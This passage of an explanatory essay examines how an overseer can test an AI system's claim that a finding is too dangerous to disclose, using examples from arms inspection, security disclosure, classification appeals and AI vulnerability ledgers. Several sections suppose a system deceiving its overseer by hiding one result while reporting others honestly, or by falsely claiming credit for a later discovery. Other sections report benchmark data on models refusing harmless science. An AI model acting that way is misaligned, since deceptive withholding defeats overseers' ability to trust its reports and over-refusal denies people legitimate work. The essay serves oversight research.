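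The proof has even less bearing on whether Google should have withheld the circuits. Trail of Bits, whose staff had studied the proof more closely than almost anyone, said that without the circuit's details they couldn't judge whether Google was right to announce it this way. Gidney went along with withholding the circuits in March but had turned against the practice by June, though the circuits hadn't changed and he never doubted that they existed.

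### Inspecting a warhead without seeing inside

Arms inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it presents are real warheads without revealing how it builds them. One solution is an automatic instrument that measures the object and displays only "valid" or "invalid". But the country might rig the electronics to pass a fake, and the inspectors might rig them to record the design.

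In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two objects without measuring the secret. The inspector first picks a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, such as one from a missile on active duty. The host then privately prepares two sets of detectors containing droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host preloads each set with a negative image of the warhead, with more bubbles where the warhead would block more neutrons.

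The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A neutron beam then passes through each object. If the object matches the negative, the two patterns cancel out, and every detector ends up with the same expected number of bubbles as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector could have predicted that number, and so learns nothing about the design from it. A fake leaves too many bubbles in some places and too few in others.

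A host with a fake warhead could prepare a negative to match it, but the trick works only if the inspector puts that negative behind the fake and not behind the reference warhead. As in the game with remainders, the host has a 50% chance of success in one round, and a smaller chance of succeeding every time as rounds are repeated. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatched negative leaves a visible pattern that may reveal part of the warhead's design.

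In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the comparison with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. When the hidden arrangement of cubes matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the expected count of about 1,200 bubbles. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced an obvious difference. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would have produced a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

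The method shows that two objects are the same, but not what either of them is. A later technique, from *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018), also compares a warhead's nuclear components with a template that somebody has already authenticated. Physical versions may also leak a little information. In the experiment reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors could work out the combined mass of the object and the filter that disguised it, and therefore an upper limit on the object's mass. A thicker filter makes that limit too high to be useful. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that the search for an ideal protocol is still unfinished after decades of research.

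### Why most of biology and chemistry has no such proof

Warhead inspection works because everyone already agrees that the reference object is a weapon. Philippe and colleagues mention forensic DNA analysis as another possible use of their approach, and a similar comparison might show that a hidden genetic sequence matches a known pathogen. But someone who claims to have found a new pathogen or poison has no agreed reference to compare it with.

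A computer can't check most claims about living things. A program can verify that a circuit adds points correctly because the rules of addition are exact and complete, but nobody has such rules for what a virus does in a human body. The system could prove in zero knowledge that a certain model gives its hidden sequence a high danger score, but the overseer would learn only what the model predicts. If the model is wrong about unfamiliar viruses, the proof could be valid even though the virus is harmless.

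A claimant can sometimes demonstrate a method on a harmless substitute. Suppose a chemist says she has a cheap way to make a family of compounds, some of them poisonous. The overseer could name a harmless member of the family, and the chemist could make it in private and send a sample to an independent laboratory. Like the factoring test, this checks the product and leaves the method hidden. It also has the same pitfalls, since she might have bought the compound or made it by a well-known method.

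The overseer would also have to assume that a method which works on the harmless compound works on the poisonous ones, even though a small change to a molecule can stop a reaction from working. Philippe and colleagues are similarly cautious about their metal cubes, and write that the system still needs tests with real nuclear materials. An arms inspector can arrange those tests under guard, but the overseer might reasonably prefer not to test the method on a poison that nobody else knows how to make.

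## Trusted reviewers, sealed records and later disclosure

People can judge many findings that a computer can't check. The company could let a few reviewers read a result in private if they promise to keep it secret. These reviewers can refute any part of the hazard claim. If result 412 is a recipe for a new poison, a chemist may notice within an hour that one of the reactions won't work. The chemist might also see that the product is no more dangerous than bleach, or recognise the recipe from a textbook that any student can buy.

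An overseer who knows no chemistry still has to trust the chemist who reviews the claim. How far the overseer should trust that review depends partly on who the chemist is and what they thought about the claim beforehand.

### The doubters Dan Kaminsky briefed

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. He told the main makers of the software before announcing it publicly, and they met privately at Microsoft in March to plan a fix. They released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for about a month, until he could explain it at a conference.

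Several experts suspected that he was presenting an old problem as new. They had known for years that an attacker could try to forge a reply to a server that was looking up a domain name. The server accepts the first reply with the right identification number, and there are only 65,536 possible numbers. But if the real reply arrived first, the attacker usually had to wait before trying again, because the server had stored the real answer.

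Thomas Ptacek, of the security company Matasano, was one of the public doubters. Kaminsky telephoned him and another sceptic, Dino Dai Zovi, and explained that an attacker could ask about an endless series of names that didn't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name started a new race between the forged and real replies, and a forged reply about any of them could also carry a false address for example.com itself. Both men changed their minds, and Ptacek wrote publicly that Kaminsky had been right.

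People who weren't on the call learned only that the doubters had changed their minds, but that was good evidence. Suppose a public sceptic would endorse a real flaw 90% of the time and a false alarm 5% of the time. The sceptic's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises a 50% probability that the flaw is real to about 95%. If a friend of the claimant would endorse real flaws just as often but false alarms 45% of the time, the ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to 67%. So an overseer should look for a reviewer who would find it awkward to agree with the claimant.

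The secret lasted 13 days after the patches came out. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a guess that was close to the truth. Matasano, a reviewer's own company, then posted its explanation by mistake, and copies spread before it could take the post down. This single case can't establish how often reviewers leak. The delay still gave people almost two weeks to install the patch. The patch also hid Kaminsky's method fairly well, because it made every kind of forged reply much harder to guess and didn't point to the new trick.

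### A procedure for withholding results

Kaminsky chose his own reviewers and the date on which he would tell everyone else. Navaie would require AI safety researchers to go through a review committee, on which the lead researcher sits with an independent reviewer and an outside expert. If the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. It would still have to name an external reviewer if the study claims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe or will be used to justify releasing a system.

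The committee states in a public log what kind of material it is withholding, how restricted the material is and when it will reconsider. The members sign the entry by name. Critics can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, badly justified or past its review date, or that the committee isn't independent enough. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

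A review date for result 412 would be useful because it would keep the system from postponing the question forever. Signatures show critics whom they can question, but they also reveal who could be bribed. A bigger weakness is that the committee is never directly asked whether the result is correct. Its members could follow every step and still seal a result with an algebra error. An overseer who borrows the procedure should add that question, and should probably let the claimant give evidence but not sit on the committee.

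Navaie also proposes choosing some safety claims by lottery for independent verification, so that a laboratory can't steer the checkers away from its weak claims. The same method would suit an AI system that makes many hazard claims. If it made 30 and half were false, a random draw of five would include at least one false claim about 98% of the time, and reviewers would read only a sixth of the supposedly dangerous results.

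### A week to find, nearly a month to check

Private review also needs reviewers who can understand the result in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. They show how much work it can take to check an AI system's findings, though they aren't examples of hazard claims, since Anthropic published both and neither threatens a system in use.

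One result concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that would let a computer prove its identity even if attackers had quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review for the U.S. standards agency NIST. In about 60 hours, the model found, developed and tested an attack that reduces the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Researchers could check the attack fairly easily because they could run it from start to finish.

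The other result is an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study shorter versions to learn how strong it is. The model found a way to attack seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster than before. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires encrypting 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so reviewers had to check the mathematics instead. The model worked on the attack for about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

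Those researchers weren't cryptographers, and specialists might have been faster. At their pace, though, a system that produced one such result a week would keep about eight people busy full time. With fewer reviewers, untested claims would accumulate, but each added reviewer raises the chance of a leak. Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a result is right, and the overseer shouldn't count that as confirmation.

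It helps to ask the claimant for a working program. Anthropic says it is much more confident in a later attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, than in the AES result. Its researchers can test the LEA attack by choosing a random key and checking whether the program recovers it within a few hours. Asking the system to read an encrypted message is the same kind of test.

### Committing to a secret in advance

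If the overseer can't find a suitable reviewer, the claimant can seal the finding and agree to open it later. A hash commitment keeps the claimant from altering it undetected in the meantime. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find a second text with the same code. The claimant publishes the code now and the text later, and anyone can recompute the code to check that they match.

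An adversary may be able to guess a short text from its code. If the system committed to the sentence "Result 412 breaks bank encryption", the adversary could compute codes for thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. The system can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the code.

The code alone is no evidence that the text contains anything of value, because a bluffer can publish one as easily as an honest claimant can. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published such codes for unpatched software flaws and acknowledged that the files behind them could be empty. The claim is tested when the record is opened. It fails if the claimant has no matching text, or if readers find the text wrong or harmless. The overseer therefore needs a firm opening date and a sealed statement of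 what the danger is supposed to be.

A dishonest claimant could also seal hundreds of guesses and open only those that turned out to be right. The remedy is a public list of every sealed record, with an explanation of what happened to each.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a list of this kind. It uses Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. It reports them privately to the software's maintainers and publishes the details after the maintainers have had time to fix them. Until then, each report is in effect a small claim that a finding is too dangerous to disclose, with an expected date for disclosure.

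Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each code in the ledger comes from a document that describes the flaw, where it is, how to reproduce it and how serious it seemed. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the public sees only the code and a date. The severity ratings appear once Anthropic has sent the report, and the project's name appears when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the document and check it against the code.

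On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the whole programme on the same date:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms judged real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

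We can't use the 94.2% to estimate how many of the other candidates are real, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the same outside check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 of them weren't vulnerabilities.

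The patches are better evidence than the firms' verdicts, because maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to repair a flaw that isn't there. Anthropic also considers patches the more reliable measure, though a slower one. The patches confirm that several hundred of the findings are real flaws, but they don't prove that the flaws were dangerous.

### What the ledger can't establish

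The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the company computed the code or put it on the page. Outsiders can be sure only that a code existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saved a copy. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the total of 1,596 reported flaws to a public mailing list the day after the page appeared. Anyone who wants to check Anthropic's dates could archive the codes in the same way.

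Anthropic never deletes a code, but it marks some entries as withdrawn or as duplicates of its other findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, together 28% of the ledger. The reasons can be innocent, since even editing a description produces a new code and entry. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the code and the date, and can't tell a clerical change from an embarrassing mistake.

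VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, asks how the share of findings judged real could rise to 94.2% with so many duplicates. It could partly because Anthropic counts a duplicate as real, since the flaw exists even if somebody has already reported it. That is a reasonable way to measure false alarms, but it exaggerates the number of separate discoveries. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

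The dates set for opening sealed records can slip too. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) listed ten undisclosed flaws already past Anthropic's 90-day limit. In November the company gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were past the limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Delay may well protect the software's users, but it can also let a claimant put off being proved wrong, so an overseer should want someone else, such as the maintainer, to confirm the reason for the delay.

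A sealed record may open on time and describe a real flaw, yet the flaw may not be a grave danger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know better than contractors how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

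### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic also made a claim about a whole model, Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, the company described only a few and published hash commitments for some others. It conceded that this made some of its claims hard to verify.

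Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, compared the published examples to a highlight reel. They noted that the contractors' agreement about severity didn't show how often the model had flagged good code. Other researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real flaw but also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits and published figures for overall performance. They didn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and they saw its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness.

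flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* was harsher. It objected that Anthropic's 244-page report on the model devoted only seven pages to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release, and gave no baseline. Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* also cites Aisle's work.

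Anthropic did have evidence that the model was unusual. Most of the flaws it described were errors in how programs use memory, which standard tools can detect automatically, so the model couldn't easily have invented them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, whose developers had already patched it. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success in it didn't mean an attack could take over an ordinary user's computer.

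Aisle's work supports Anthropic's claim that the flaws are real but weakens its case for holding back Mythos Preview. If cheap public models can find the same flaws, holding it back protects fewer people. How many fewer depends partly on whether Aisle's models had to search whole programs or only examine code already known to be faulty.

By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of them. VulnCheck thought the findings were underwhelming. But attackers would also have exploited very few of the flaws if withholding the details had worked, so the number of attacks doesn't show whether the precaution succeeded or the danger was exaggerated.

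Claims that a model is too dangerous to release are easier to test than similar claims about a finding, because a tester can use a model without taking a copy but can't read a finding without learning it. The tester can work on the developer's computers, give the model problems with known answers and count its false alarms. The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models in this hands-on way. The claim that a model is exceptionally dangerous would fail if public models did just as well on problems that were new to all of them.

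Either claim can be true without the other. A model that has found thousands of real flaws may still be wrong about a particular result. A developer can also restrict access to a model but publish its findings. Anthropic released the HAWK and AES attacks in full, although it had decided against a general release of the model that discovered them.

### Waiting for someone else to find it

An overseer with no trusted reviewer and no date for opening the sealed record can still wait for other people to make the same discovery. If they publish it, they confirm that the finding exists, and everyone can judge how dangerous it is. If nobody does, that refutes at most a prediction that someone would publish it by a particular date. The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how long the wait can be.

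IBM designed DES in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the U.S. government. The government adopted DES in 1977. Some of the tables that scramble the data had changed during development, and neither IBM nor the agency would fully explain why. Many cryptographers suspected that the agency had planted a secret weakness.

Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that follows how small differences between messages spread through a cipher. It worked very well against several other ciphers, but DES was surprisingly resistant. They found that small changes to the tables in DES could make it much weaker.

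Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, wrote in 1994 that the team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After talking to the agency, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

Coppersmith had better evidence than his word when he said in 1994 that the designers had known about differential cryptanalysis 20 years earlier, because the tables had been public since the 1970s. They resist the technique far better than random tables usually do, which would be a remarkable accident if the designers hadn't known about it. The published tables worked rather like a sealed record, which others could read once Biham and Shamir had discovered the technique.

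The critics of DES were right, however, that its 56-bit key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned of this in 1977, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found such a key in less than three days. IBM's good reason for keeping quiet about the tables did not justify the short key.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Suppose a cryptographer in 1985 had heard a rumour that IBM had a secret way to attack ciphers, but after eleven years nobody had published one. That silence would have been only weak evidence against the rumour. If outsiders had a 30% chance of finding and publishing a real technique in that time, their silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which would lower the probability that the rumour was true from 50% to about 41%.

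Silence also doesn't mean that nobody else has found the secret. The agency evidently understood the technique when it discussed the matter with IBM, so at least two organisations knew about it and neither published it.

An overseer could start a search instead of waiting, perhaps with another AI system, but a failed search may not mean much either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic had models look for 21 real flaws in older versions of software. Given only the source code and three attempts at each flaw, the best method, using Claude Mythos 5, rediscovered 11 and missed the other ten (48%). On those figures, a failed search only about halves the odds that a flaw exists.

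The same method found 20 of the 21 when the researchers told the model which rule the program was supposed to obey. If a search with that kind of hint failed, it would cut the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. But the overseer of result 412 could get such a hint only from the system, and a hint that makes a finding much easier to rediscover might be too dangerous to give.

Memory may have inflated the models' results. When the researchers asked about the flaws without showing any code, the newer models recalled at least eight of the ten that people had disclosed by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 flaws were unfamiliar to every model, and a later version, Mythos 5.2, found five of those nine. A search for a new flaw might fail more often than the headline figures suggest.

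The attack on AES shows that a discovery can depend on persistence. Mythos Preview's first runs produced no improvement and a report that there was nothing easy to find. The researchers prompted it to look for harder ideas, and some days later it found the attack. An overseer who stopped after the first runs would have had a confident report from a leading AI system that nothing was there.

In software, however, other people now seem to rediscover flaws quickly. Anthropic's test also turned up 316 flaws outside the original 21, and maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them. Garrity found 18 cases in the ledger where a patch came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic said it could no longer assume that independent rediscovery was unlikely. From January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes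 them.

When rediscovery is that likely, a lack of publications is stronger evidence that the claimed result isn't real. If other researchers would find and publish a real result within a year nine times out of ten, a year without a publication cuts the odds that the result is real to a tenth of what they were. But secrecy then delays the result's spread for less time, and criminals who find it won't announce it. An overseer who decides to wait should first have the system seal a full description of result 412. Otherwise, when somebody publishes a similar discovery, the system could claim that this was the result it had withheld.

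## How often claims of danger hold up when they are checked

While result 412 stays sealed, the overseer can look at how earlier warnings turned out. Some may have come from the system itself, and governments, scientists and AI companies have all made claims of danger that somebody later reviewed.

### When a record carries over

People who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still find out whether the expert has been right before. Goldman (2001) suggests in *Experts* that this may be a layperson's best evidence when two experts disagree. Laypeople may be unable to judge an expert's answers when they are given, but they can check some of them later, because a question that is hard now can become easy. In 2000 only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who keeps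 getting such questions right early must know something that other people don't.

Goldman adds that many expert questions have a great many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure an ailment, so a guess is unlikely to be right. The question "Is this finding dangerous?" has only two, and a system that called everything dangerous would be right about every dangerous finding. The overseer therefore also needs the system's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless findings it calls dangerous.

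A good record can mislead if the claimant behaves differently where nobody can check. If an employee must hand in receipts only for expenses above $50, and those claims are all accurate, the employer has still learned little about whether the claims for $49 taxi rides are accurate. A system could likewise hide one result and report all the others honestly. The record is more useful if the claimant can't tell in advance which claims somebody will check.

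The inference also fails if the hidden cases differ in kind from the checked ones. Security firms judged 94.2% of the software flaws they reviewed for Anthropic to be real, but a tester can often settle whether a flaw is real by running a program. There is no test that simple for whether a new compound would make a practical weapon.

A claimant's interests also matter. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Government agencies have a similar interest when they decide whether to keep their own files secret.

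### Secrets on appeal

Since 1996 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a group of American officials, has checked some of those decisions. It hears appeals when an agency refuses a request to declassify a document. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the National Security Council and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and they decide by majority vote. Most of them work for bodies that keep secrets themselves, so a vote for release is fairly good evidence that the agency had withheld too much.

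ISCAP's *Highlights of Activities of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* gives totals for the panel's first six and a half years. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) gives a later set. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supports the panel, gives figures for fiscal 2024.

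| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy fully upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to December 2002 | 355 | 104 (29%) | 165 (47%) | 86 (24%) |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal 2019 alone | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 alone | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

The share of documents from which the panel releases more has hardly changed over the long run. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a group that campaigns for access to government records, reported that the panel had released more from over 1,800 of more than 2,400 documents through fiscal 2015. The share varies a good deal from year to year, partly because the panel now decides so few cases.

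Up to 2002 the panel released something from 76% of the documents and kept something secret in 71% of them. A partial release upholds part of the agency's claim, so the agency was wrong about everything it had withheld in only 29% of the documents. The partial releases may be the most useful part of the record for an overseer, because they show how often an agency withheld a whole passage when a narrower cut would have been enough. That is a good reason to ask the system which lines of result 412 are dangerous.

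The danger of disclosing a document also fades as the document ages. Most of the documents in the panel's 2002 cases dated from the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, and a telegram about Italian politics that was sensitive in 1962 may be harmless forty years later. Its release counts against the agency that refused a request for it decades later, unless the danger passed during the appeal, but doesn't show that the official who first classified it was mistaken. Unredacted's writer, who often files appeals, waited six years for decisions on two appeals over Navy documents.

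The appealed documents are also not a random sample. People appeal when they care about a document and think they can win, and Unredacted advises against appealing over a few missing sentences. Three people account for 412 of the documents the panel reviewed between 2015 and 2019, and it released at least part of 88% of those. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) points out that the panel's staff weigh several factors, not just the order of arrival, when choosing which appeals to take first. The National Archives says an appeal that raises a new issue may move ahead of one on a familiar topic. About 1,200 appeals were pending in fiscal 2024, when the panel decided 14.

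Even a perfect sample of refusals wouldn't give the agencies' false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless documents they withhold. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 are dangerous. It withholds all 100, along with 1% of the harmless ones, which is 99 documents. Its false-alarm rate is only 1%, yet a panel that reviewed every refusal would overturn about half of them. To calculate the rate for real agencies, someone would also have to count the harmless documents they released without a dispute.

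The panel said in its account of 2002 that agencies were following the rules more closely and that it was reversing their decisions less often. But Unredacted wrote that some agencies keep refusing to release the same kinds of documents regardless of the panel's rulings. Agencies also don't always record their reasons for secrecy. ISOO (2024) reviewed 38 of the guides that tell officials what to classify and found that 13% left out the rationale for some or all of their entries. A missing rationale gives a later reviewer less to check, though the information may still be harmful.

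The panel also upholds some very broad refusals. In 2026 it twice let the CIA neither confirm nor deny having the requested records, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. Outsiders can't tell from those rulings whether the CIA had any records to withhold.

### The bird flu papers

Sometimes experts change their minds about a finding within months. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the U.S. government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

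The board read revised papers in March 2012 and reversed itself, voting unanimously to let Kawaoka's paper appear in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's do so. It had changed its view of the danger and of the case for secrecy. The existence of the viruses had never been in dispute. The revised version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that no ferret had died after catching his virus through the air. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Officials had found no practical way to give the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them.

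Both papers came out that year, and no attack based on them is known. That is weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong, since few people could do the work and fewer would want to. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full after reading everything. The case shows that the same reviewers can change a decision to withhold when they look again, but it doesn't count as a clear false alarm.

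### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

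By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model, which they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce, so withholding the original achieved much less in its last few months. The claim of danger still had some basis, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model as a precaution and hadn't predicted a disaster, though critics often cite the case as a false alarm. Someone who withholds anything with at least a 10% chance of causing grave harm might estimate every risk correctly and still see nine out of ten cases turn out harmless. To score an AI system's warnings fairly, an overseer should make it attach a probability to each one. If about a tenth of the findings it rates at 10% prove dangerous, the system is judging those risks well,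 even though most of the findings were harmless.

### How often AI systems refuse harmless science

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems refuse scientific requests they ought to accept. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 biology tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that stick to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 hide a hazard. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only someone who examines the attached file will see that it is a toxin.

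The study tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times on each task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly all the combinations refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hidden hazards. Those that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that they were reacting to alarming words in the request.

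Some refusals of routine tasks are correct. Wintermute and colleagues say these tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and that refusing them applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do. Half of the 16 authors work for American Wetware or LatchBio, companies that may have their own reasons to want fewer refusals.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test by another company's researchers, has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that keep the task the same but vary the danger. One set asks first for a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, then for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on a U.S. government list of dangerous agents. The test also includes 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. The team says it had noticed in its own work that one provider would answer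 a routine question that another would flatly refuse.

Overall refusal rates on the 141 design requests ranged from under 1% for Llama 3.3 to about 95% for Kimi K2.6, across 19 models. A third of the requests were harmless, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than 80% of those, which is a high rate of false alarms. It also refused the harmful requests in all 75 trials, but a refusal is weak evidence of danger when the model refuses nearly everything. Llama 3.3 had the opposite problem, refusing the harmful requests in only 1 of 75 trials.

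Weidener and colleagues score a model by the share of the riskiest design requests it refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, so it refused at most about 21% of the harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting risky requests, so an overseer who had relied on the earlier versions' record would have been misled.

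Other tests found fewer false alarms. Most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* (2026) answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two filters that screen requests before they reach a model, using 300 harmless requests about proteins. A general-purpose filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, wrongly blocked 11.3% of them, while one built for biology blocked 1.0%. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the system and on how alarming the harmless requests look.

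### Refusing a request and claiming a danger

These rates don't carry over directly to a claim like the one about result 412, because much of the refusing is done by providers' filters rather than by the models. In Wintermute and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only 4%. A filter of that kind screens requests without assessing whether a finding is dangerous.

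A model can also recognise a problem and help anyway. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) rewrote requests for help with research fraud as questions about whether the act was acceptable. Across eight models, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. The models recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so the original refusal rate understated their ability to recognise it.

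A claim that a finding is hazardous is a judgment, so it is closer to deciding whether a task is acceptable than to refusing to do it. Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to decide whether each biology task should go ahead. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, or about a third of those that got past the filter, far more than the 4% it refused when asked to do the work. The share of hidden hazards that GPT-5.5 and Grok caught rose slightly, from 13% before to between 14.5% and 19.6%. The researchers take this as an early sign that reasoning helps, but they call the estimates preliminary because the filters let so few tasks through. On these numbers, GPT-5.5's false alarms may have grown faster than its correct detections.

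A system's warnings about its own results also differ from a model's refusals in ways that rewording can't remove. A model that receives a request has to guess what a stranger wants to do with the answer. A system that calls its own result dangerous has seen the whole result, which could make its warnings more accurate than refusals, but it may also have something to gain by withholding the result, which could make them less accurate. The company would have to measure the accuracy of the warnings directly.

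### Planting findings of known danger

The overseer could do that by mixing problems whose answers experts already know into the system's ordinary work. Some answers should look alarming but be harmless, such as a way to break a cipher nobody uses any more. Others should be real hazards with a remedy in place, such as a flaw in a program whose users have all installed the fix. Because the system works out each answer itself, any warning it gives is about its own finding. The overseer then counts how many harmless answers the system calls dangerous and how many real hazards it catches. The test needs real hazards because a system that never gave warnings would get a perfect score on harmless answers alone.

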